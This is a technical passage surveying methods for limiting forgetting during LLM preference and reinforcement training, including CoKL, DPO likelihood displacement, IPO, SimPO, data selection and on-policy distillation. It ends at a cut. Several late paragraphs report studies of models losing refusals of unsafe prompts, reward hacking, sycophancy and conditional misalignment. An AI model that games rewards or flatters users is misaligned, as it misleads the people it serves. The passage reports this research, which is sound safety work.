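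Most of the benefit to mathematics came from revisiting the old problems. Simply training on the stored correct answers kept mathematics scores within half a point of CoKL's. CoKL's advantage was in the chat reward, which was higher than the simpler method's by 5 points at 0.6B, 1.4 at 1.7B and 0.2 at 4B. On the paper's combined score, which rescales both measures and averages them, CoKL beats the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.4 points out of 100. According to the paper, the advantage shrinks when forgetting is mild.

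The protection was also less even than the average suggests. At 4B, CoKL prevented most of the damage on held-out problems from the same source as the stored ones, where accuracy was 60.3 before chat training, 43.1 after it without a penalty, and 57.4 with CoKL. It prevented hardly any on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, where the corresponding scores were 57.6, 39.0 and 41.0. Even within mathematics, the protection seems not to have extended far beyond the stored prompts.

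The comparison with the full KL(π ‖ π_ref) penalty is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose its β of 0.001 from three values tested only on the 1.7B model, then reused it at the other sizes. At 4B, training with this penalty did more damage than training without it, which suggests poor tuning or instability. The baselines also did not include a standard RLHF penalty on the chat prompts themselves, so the experiments don't establish how much CoKL improves on ordinary practice.

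The paper also proves that a full KL penalty keeps the optimal chance of a correct answer below 1, while CoKL allows it to reach 1. The proof assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. In the experiments they applied to different prompts, so the theorem offers only limited support for the results.

In further tests on the 1.7B model, removing the push toward stored answers eliminated nearly all the protection. A β of 0.1 protected mathematics less well than the chosen value of 1, and a β of 10 limited improvement in chat. At all three model sizes, the chat reward fell when an extra term was added to keep the model's overall accuracy from dropping below the reference model's, and the term did not consistently help mathematics. The chat reward is a reasonable but imperfect measure. GPT-5.6 Sol rated responses without seeing the reward scores, and its preference, when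 it had one, matched the reward's on 75% of pairs.

CoKL is also slower, because the model has to keep answering long mathematics problems during chat training. With the 0.6B model, the first step took 323 seconds, compared with 205 seconds for plain GRPO. The method also needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. If answers have a continuous score, a threshold can separate the two, but for abilities such as writing well, the score would probably have to come from another learned model, which would make its own errors.

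## Anchoring the model in direct preference optimization

Because DPO samples no fresh responses, training code has nothing on which to charge a KL penalty, and the reference model enters through the loss instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived that loss from the formula for the optimal policy π* under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

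r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, which one can read off from its log-ratios, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Like a reward model, DPO assumes that a labeler prefers response y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. The Z terms cancel in the difference, which makes the method practical, because nobody has to compute Z. Fitting the remaining expression to the data by maximum likelihood gives

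L_DPO = −ln σ(β · h)

h = ln( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − ln( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) )

where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The product β · h is the margin.

In reinforcement learning, β scales the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In DPO, it converts a gap in log-ratios, h, into a gap in reward. If labelers prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and the loss is lowest at h = 1/β. At β = 0.5, h is 2 nats, which multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 7. At β = 0.1, h is 10 nats and the factor is about 22,000. A smaller β therefore allows more drift, as it does in reinforcement learning.

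Each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with weight β · σ(−βh). The weight is half of β at the start and falls to 0.7% of β when the margin βh reaches 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. However, the weight never reaches zero, so every pair continues to exert some push.

### A constraint on the ratio alone

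The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference. Take a prompt with three possible answers and a single training pair, in which "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected. Models A and B are two possible results of training:

| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.20 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
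| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| KL from the reference model (nats) | 0 | 0.22 | 1.38 |

In both trained models "No" is 20 times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, so the margin and the loss are identical. But in Model B both answers in the pair have become less likely, and the model now answers "Yes" 79% of the time. Reinforcement learning would distinguish the two models, because the reward model would score the "Yes" samples and Model B's KL penalty would be six times Model A's.

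In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) work through a similar case for a related loss. When the data cover only two of three possible responses, infinitely many policies are optimal, because the third response can have any probability as long as the other two keep the right ratio. Real datasets typically contain only two of the vast number of possible responses to a prompt. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes that the data almost never supply enough constraints, and that the KL regularization then fails. In practice, training starts at the reference model and takes small steps, which rules out most of the stranger optima, but this protection comes from the optimizer and β does not control it.

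The constraint also weakens when the labels look certain. Suppose four in five labelers would prefer the chosen response, but only one was asked. In the data, that response wins 100% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite reward gap, so the best h is infinite at every β. Azar and colleagues showed this in a toy problem with three responses and one comparison per pair. DPO put all its probability on the overall winner, however strong the regularization. They suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward model underfits such labels and assigns finite scores, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model.

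### Likelihood displacement

Model B is invented, but real models do the same thing. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

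Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" rose. The preferred token could also lose probability when the two answers were opposites, but this did less harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of the exact token "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the notable gains went to variants such as "yes".

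Razin and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the model's representations. Each token has an output vector, and a training step on a pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two answers are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, which for "No" and "Never" presumably includes the negation. The remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen answer, and any other token whose vector points that way gains probability.

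For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the internal states (hidden embeddings) that the model produces as it reads each response. With S⁺ as the sum of these states over the chosen response and S⁻ as the sum over the rejected one, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on subsets of 512. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost, and on the lowest-scoring pairs they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier candidate explanation, predicted almost nothing.

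Displacement can undo the alignment that training was meant to add. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to each unsafe prompt, labeled refusals as preferable, and trained with DPO. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Refusal was the training's only goal, so a tradeoff with helpfulness can't explain the result. The researchers think displacement may mostly be benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO often improves benchmark scores.

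### Adding a likelihood term

The SFT retention term addresses displacement directly by charging the model when the chosen response becomes less likely:

L = L_DPO − λ · (1/|y_w|) · ln π(y_w)

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response and λ sets the weight. In the three-answer example with λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.66 for Model A and 1.39 for Model B, so training now favors Model A. The term contains no reference model. It is ordinary imitation of the chosen text, whoever wrote it, and it does nothing for responses outside the dataset.

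Several published methods include a term of this kind. Liu and colleagues named the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO) in 2024, and Pang and colleagues used a closely related objective for reasoning the same year. DPOP, CPO and BoNBoN have similar terms. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a DPO stage that adds a likelihood term on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2, though Meta's use of the term doesn't show how much it helped.

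In the refusal experiment, adding the retention term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the displacement returned. The filter tended to remove pairs of two refusals and keep pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer.

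### A tax with the term in place

A retention term keeps the chosen responses likely but doesn't necessarily preserve the model's other abilities. Yuan tested this in the November 2026 study of Qwen3.5-4B, using DPO on per-token average log-probabilities with β = 0.5 and a retention weight of 0.5. The training set came from 647 synthetic pairs about financial filings. In 447 pairs, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its figures and dates. In the other 200, the rejected response called the wrong software tool.

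Yuan trained with eight random seeds and tested each model on 160 items per task:

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Mean change (points) | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company, section and date | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| Writing a tool call in JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Choosing one of five routing labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

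Before the main runs, Yuan decided to count an ability as preserved only if a statistical equivalence test showed that it had changed by no more than 5 points. Extraction passed. The JSON task narrowly failed because one of its confidence intervals reached −5.31, and routing failed on every seed.

By the end of training, the chosen responses' average log-probability per token was within about 0.05 nats of the reference model's, while the rejected responses' average had fallen by 14 nats, making a typical rejected token about a million times less likely. Suppressing rejected responses accounted for over 96% of the margin. This is consistent with the retention term working as intended, but the routing score still collapsed. The size of the margin is uncertain because it was about 7 on the 4-bit compressed weights used in training and about 3 when Yuan loaded the same adapters onto uncompressed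 weights.

The model had already lost 8.6 points on routing after 20 of the 180 training steps. When the margin reached about 3, it was inventing labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, on 20% of items. By the end of training, it invented labels on 11% of items and chose a valid but incorrect label on 26%, up from 15% at step 20. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its one-label answers differ most from the long prose that dominates the preference data. Three tasks are too few to test this, and extraction had another advantage, since at least half its items concerned a company and filing section that also appeared in the preference data.

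On extraction, accuracy under strict string matching averaged only 61.6% at a margin of about 3, which would have looked like a collapse. Most of the answers marked wrong were ones such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". With a scorer that treated these as the same, accuracy was 98.8%. Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot run and fixed the scoring rule before the main experiment. Anyone who measures an alignment tax with exact-match scoring could mistake a difference in formatting for a loss of capability.

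The study's main gap is that it had no control without the retention term. The term might have reduced the tax, left it unchanged or added to it, since its own gradient also moves the weights. Yuan also trained only one model, using LoRA on 8 of its 32 layers (0.034% of the parameters) and pairs that were easy to tell apart. The study didn't test safety or whether a judge preferred the new responses. The results show that a large loss can occur elsewhere even when the chosen response is anchored, but not how often this happens.

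### Bounding the margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, deals with the labels that look certain. It replaces the reward in the KL-regularized objective with the probability of winning a comparison. A probability cannot exceed 1, so it cannot swamp the KL term, whereas *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that DPO's implicit reward can. The resulting loss is

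L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5 nats, and the loss penalizes values above 5 as well as below it. Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and labelers always prefer the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 1 at every β. IPO settles at 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the model moves from the reference.

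The drawback is that every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this pushes too hard on pairs where the better response is only slightly better, and too little on pairs where the difference is large. Like DPO, IPO also doesn't account for the ratio. Models A and B have the same h, so their IPO losses are equal too, and Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they repeated their one-token experiments with IPO. A bounded margin limits how far the two responses move apart, whereas a retention term limits how far the chosen response's probability falls. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses.

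### Dropping the reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went the other way and removed the reference model:

L_SimPO = −ln σ( β · [ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)] − γ )

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token under the model in training, β is only a scale factor (usually 2 to 2.5), and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. The SimPO paper argues that DPO rewards a change relative to the reference model, whereas the responses users receive depend on the trained model's own probabilities. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO optimizes that comparison directly. It also took about 20% less time and used 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation.

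The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 chat prompts. CPO also uses no reference model, but it includes a likelihood term on the chosen response.

| Method | Mistral-7B, from base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B, from base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
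| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO came first in every column, and both methods with extra restraint on the margin or the chosen response did worse than plain DPO. CPO differs from DPO in more than its likelihood term, so its low scores are only weak evidence against retention. The ranking may also be unstable. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants showed a statistically significant improvement over the original.

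SimPO has no explicit tie to the earlier model. Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence still stayed fairly small, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied preference data and language models' general resistance to forgetting. They measured it on chosen responses from a held-out set, which is weak evidence about drift in areas such as mathematics. They also found that as they raised γ, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, while the win rate rose at first and then fell. They warn that a model trained this way could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. A developer who uses SimPO therefore relies on early stopping and a cautious learning rate, and has to check old abilities separately.

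### Choosing the pairs

Changing which pairs the model trains on can lower the tax without touching the loss. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, published a method called BALIGN in August. It gives each pair a risk score with three parts:

- **Reference margin.** The gap between the reference model's average log-probabilities per token for the two responses. If the model already strongly favors the chosen response, the pair teaches little, and if it strongly favors the rejected one, learning the preference takes a large change.
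- **Length difference.** When one response is much longer, length dominates the margin and inflates the update.
- **Word overlap.** How closely the vocabulary of the prompt and chosen response matches that of general-capability data.

To check the scores, they sorted a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into five equal groups by each score and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. The average drop on five capability benchmarks rose from 0.08 points in the group with the lowest reference-margin risk to 3.48 in the group with the highest. Across the groups sorted by length difference, it rose from 0.38 to 2.19. Word overlap had no clear effect on forgetting, but the group with the most overlap learned the preferences less than half as well as the group with the least.

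BALIGN combines the scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk, about 2,200 of 44,000 in the helpfulness set. Kim and colleagues compared training on these pairs with training on the full dataset and on a random 5%, using DPO at β = 0.1 and updating all the weights. Each cell shows the capability loss, averaged over tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics, followed by the gain in preference accuracy, both in points.

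| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| BALIGN 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the reduction in forgetting comes from training on less data. For Llama on harmlessness, training on a random 5% of the data reduced forgetting from 5.42 to 1.08 points, and careful selection reduced it only slightly further, to 0.93. The larger benefit of careful selection is better alignment. BALIGN matched or beat the full dataset's preference accuracy in all four cases, while the random subset never did. BALIGN also stayed ahead of the other selection methods for β from 0.01 to 0.5, which is stronger evidence than a result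 at a single setting. Scoring takes little compute because it needs at most one pass of the data through the reference model.

The weak point is how Kim and colleagues measured alignment. They used preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Model B in the earlier example would score perfectly on its pair while still answering "Yes". They did not have a judge compare the models' responses or count refusals of harmful requests, so the harmlessness gains in particular need a test on generated text. Their filter also differs from the one that worked for refusals. It favors pairs in which the reference model assigns the two responses about equal probability, and two near-identical refusals could easily pass.

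## Training on the model's own outputs

On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model as it trains. PPO and GRPO use it, while SFT and ordinary DPO usually learn from text written by people, other models or an older copy of the model. Sampling from the current model limits drift even without a KL penalty, because training cannot reinforce a response that the model never produces.

In the earlier three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and B and C are correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers raises the probabilities of B and C roughly in proportion to how often the model already gives them. In the ideal case, it reaches perfect accuracy, keeps their 2:1 ratio and ends 1.2 nats from the reference model. SFT on examples that all happen to use C also reaches perfect accuracy, but ends 2.3 nats away.

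*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct responses gives the distribution with the lowest KL(π ‖ π_ref) of any that is always correct. Under conditions that neural networks only partly meet, policy-gradient training with a binary correctness reward then converges to the always-correct policy closest to its starting point.

### Forgetting and distance on the new task

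In experiments published in September 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning (GRPO for the language models) that used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT solutions for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. The researchers measured what the language models forgot using six benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and tests of instruction following and code.

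The researchers trained dozens of models at different settings and compared Pareto fronts, so the result does not depend on one learning rate. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, those scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. SFT on chemistry had the same tradeoff at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

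To find what predicts forgetting, they used a toy task that allowed hundreds of runs per method. A small network learned to label images of digits by parity, with any even digit accepted for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. Forgetting meant losing accuracy on images of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method. The reverse, KL(π ‖ π_ref), explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL(π_ref ‖ π) explained 71%. A developer can measure KL(π_ref ‖ π) during training without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

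### Own responses or wrong responses

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two obvious ways. It uses the model's own responses, and it pushes down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
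| Written by other models | SFT: much more forgetting | SimPO: much more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce is equivalent to sampling from the model and running SFT on the correct outputs. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, behaved like SFT. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, the two on-policy methods, also moved the model much less in KL for the same accuracy. The difference in this experiment therefore came from on-policy data rather than negative examples. SimPO might forget less if its pairs were sampled from the current model, but the experiment did not test this.

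Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), MMLU or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They measured the average drop across a mathematics test, two safety datasets and the tasks the model was not trained on. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT responses. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO and has no group baseline. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task, then the drop elsewhere, in points.

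| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

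SFT learned more than GRPO on IFEval, which may explain part of its larger drop in existing capabilities there. On Countdown, GRPO learned far more than SFT with no drop. REINFORCE's small drops are weaker evidence that it preserves capabilities where it also learned little.

The samples have to come from the current model. Chen and colleagues also tried self-SFT, which samples once from the initial model and trains on the correct responses. After self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 28.9 after training on the 70B model's responses. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own unfiltered samples also lowered its instruction-following score at any practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that every finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates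 change the model, and it then trains on samples that no longer match its own distribution.

Sampling new outputs at every step takes a lot of compute and may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues regenerated the SFT data at the start of each epoch (a pass through the prompts). Two Qwen2.5 models trained this way matched or beat ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with mild or no forgetting.

### Forward and reverse KL

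These results contradict a common intuition about KL divergence. SFT on samples from the target policy π* minimizes the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which follows from the earlier formula for J(π). Both measure how far π is from the target, not from the reference model.

As the yes-or-no example showed, forward KL penalizes dropping a likely answer far more than reverse KL does. Reinforcement learning should therefore lose old modes (clusters of likely responses) more readily than SFT and forget more.

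Chen and colleagues examine this with bell curves. Their target has an old hump centered at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new hump at 3.5 with the rest. When the model is a single bell curve that starts on the old hump, the intuition holds. When its overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one has fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The overlap falls in both cases because a single curve can't reach the new hump without leaving the old one.

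The order reverses when the model has two humps, one near the old hump and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare hump to the new target and left the old one largely intact. Forward KL stretched the spare hump and then took probability from the old one, reducing its overlap by 0.12. Forward KL protects the humps that appear in its training data, but these samples came only from the new hump, just as SFT data often cover only the new task. A lower learning rate avoided the damage, but the model failed to learn the new hump.

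A language model can already produce many kinds of response, so the two-hump case is probably the better analogy. In that case, reverse KL also damaged the old hump when the spare hump started 4 to 6 units from its target instead of 3, and the damage grew with distance. This suggests that on-policy training may lose its advantage on tasks where the model produces nothing close to a good response.

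### Whether distance causes forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues support the correlation with experiments that changed the training labels. In the toy task, they computed the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's tradeoff between new-task performance and forgetting. Changing the target distribution thus changed forgetting as the theory predicts, even though the algorithm was still SFT. But new labels change more than the KL, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't explain how a shift on the new task damages old abilities.

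The relationship was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between KL(π_ref ‖ π) and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forgot more after self-SFT on MMLU than after SFT on the larger model's responses, even though its KL was lower (39 against 48 nats). Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14 points after self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of 3 nats, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 35 nats. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because raw KL depends on response length, which differs between tasks.

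In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a case that seems to contradict the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL from the original than the SFT model did, but retained more of its old abilities. It also still used about 68% of the attention heads the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. However, they measured KL on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about KL on the new task. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

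### Learned rewards and the KL penalty

When the training data are on-policy, a KL penalty seems to add little protection against forgetting on checkable tasks. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the KL coefficient β set to 0.05 and to zero, and the tradeoff between gain and forgetting was similar except for the Llama models on IFEval.

The proof in *RL's Razor* does not cover preference rewards. With a correct-or-not reward, training has nothing left to improve once every answer is correct. A learned reward model can nearly always score one response slightly above another, so training without a penalty keeps changing the model. If A, B and C earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the unpenalized optimum is to give C every time, which is 2.3 nats from the reference model. SFT on C ended up at the same policy.

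On-policy sampling has not prevented the alignment tax. InstructGPT's PPO training was on-policy, and so was the unpenalized chat training in the CoKL experiments, which erased most of the smallest Qwen3 model's mathematics score. A larger example comes from Evon v3.3, an open 32-billion-parameter model for Indian languages described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). The developers trained an unreleased branch of the model against a learned judge of response quality. The branch gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But its scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short answer from a passage, mostly because it now put the answer inside a sentence. Its translation score fell by 17 points, and it often copied the Indian-language source when asked to write English.

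Checkable rewards can have side effects too. During reinforcement learning of the released Evon model, the share of answers written in English on an Indian-language reading test rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. No reward covered the choice of language, but English responses happened to earn higher rewards. On-policy updates keep the model close to its existing behaviour, but they still change any behaviour that correlates with reward.

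### Distilling from an earlier checkpoint

If the developer still has the checkpoint from before the damage, that checkpoint can serve as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, and training reduces the divergence between the two models' predictions, usually KL(student ‖ teacher). Distillation from an earlier checkpoint therefore amounts to a KL penalty with no reward. Thinking Machines Lab points out that code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to replace the reference model with the teacher.

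In October 2025 the company tested this on a copy of Qwen3-8B that it had trained on internal documents. The original Qwen3-8B was the teacher, and the prompts were general chat requests.

| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 | 85 |
| After documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mix, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

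Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction following, and the model kept all of its new knowledge. However, the loss came from SFT on documents rather than preference training.

Evon's developers used distillation to repair damage from training with a learned judge. They took the judge-trained model as the student and its predecessor as the teacher, and used about 30,000 mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. Distillation recovered 81% of the loss across six damaged benchmarks, even though the prompts included no translation or passage-reading tasks. The model kept all of its MMLU-Pro gain and about three-quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but only a third of its gain on a graduate-level science test. Its scores fell by 2.6 points on IFEval and by 4.8 on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages. Distillation moves the student toward the teacher in all its behaviour,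 including where the student had improved. These benchmarks also don't show how much of the judge's preferences the model retained.

*Agentic-OPD* (2026) uses several earlier checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run as teachers. It distills only on the student's failed attempts at problems where a teacher does better. The resulting models beat ordinary GRPO in all five domains tested, though they did not fully recover lost capabilities and performance on some tasks got worse.

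The direction of the KL divergence can also matter. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), distillation with forward KL lowered scores on IFEval and a chat benchmark at both student sizes, while reverse KL raised them. Evon's developers weighted the two directions equally because forward KL restores probability to forms that the student has almost stopped using.

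The information given to the teacher also affects how much the model forgets. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on code. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite after training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO learned the first two faster than GRPO, but its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher was updated more quickly to match the student, performance collapsed almost to zero. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

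Wang and colleagues explain the risk with a proof. A teacher that has seen one solution favors it, even if others are just as correct. Matching that teacher generally moves the student further than is needed to reach the same success rate, as SFT on response C did. On-policy sampling only determines which outputs receive feedback, and the student still moves toward the teacher.

### What happens to alignment

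Most of the evidence on alignment concerns whether it survives on-policy training on other tasks, and these results are good. Chen and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. It started at 41.6% and stayed between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO on each of the three tasks, but fell to 23.5%, 11.6% and 0% after SFT. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left harmfulness scores about unchanged across several models, while SFT raised them substantially.

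On-policy data can also teach alignment directly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a student on prompts that contain a jailbreak or a hint of the user's opinion. The teacher starts as the same model but sees the prompt without the jailbreak or hint, and per-token reverse KL pulls the student toward the teacher's behaviour. The method relies on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt.

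On-policy training protects some models more than others, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied a technique for keeping bad behaviour from spreading, which trains the model on the behaviour alongside an instruction that explains it away. When the researchers later repeated the instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own responses and 22% after training on another model's. On-policy training substantially reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

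Staying close to an earlier model also preserves its faults. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy, or undue deference to the user, through the training stages of SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. All three base models often gave up correct answers when a user objected and tended to accept a user's framing of a problem. Excessive validation of the user rose sharply at SFT. A method that holds a model near its base would tend to keep the first two faults, and one that holds it near its SFT checkpoint could keep all three.

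Training a model on its own answers can strengthen unwanted habits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be consistent reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy. The paper attributes this to the models being consistently sycophantic, while their reward hacking varied. Sycophancy increased most in base models and hardly at all in instruction-tuned ones, so whether the method does harm could depend on the starting checkpoint.

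## Mixing in pretraining text and replaying earlier examples

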